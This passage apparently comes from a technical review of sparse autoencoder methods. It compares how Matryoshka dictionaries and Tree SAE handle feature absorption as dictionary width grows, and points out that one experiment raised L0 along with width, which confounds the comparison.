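Only two of these methods have absorption results at more than one width. Bussmann and colleagues averaged results over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, and found that Matryoshka dictionaries held steady or improved with width on almost every score, while other designs often got worse. *Tree SAE* reports that its design beat Matryoshka dictionaries at 6,144 latents and roughly matched them at larger widths. But its experiment raised L0 in proportion to width, from 8 to 32 to 64. Because higher L0 reduces absorption and greater width increases it, the results don't show how either design responds to width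 alone.
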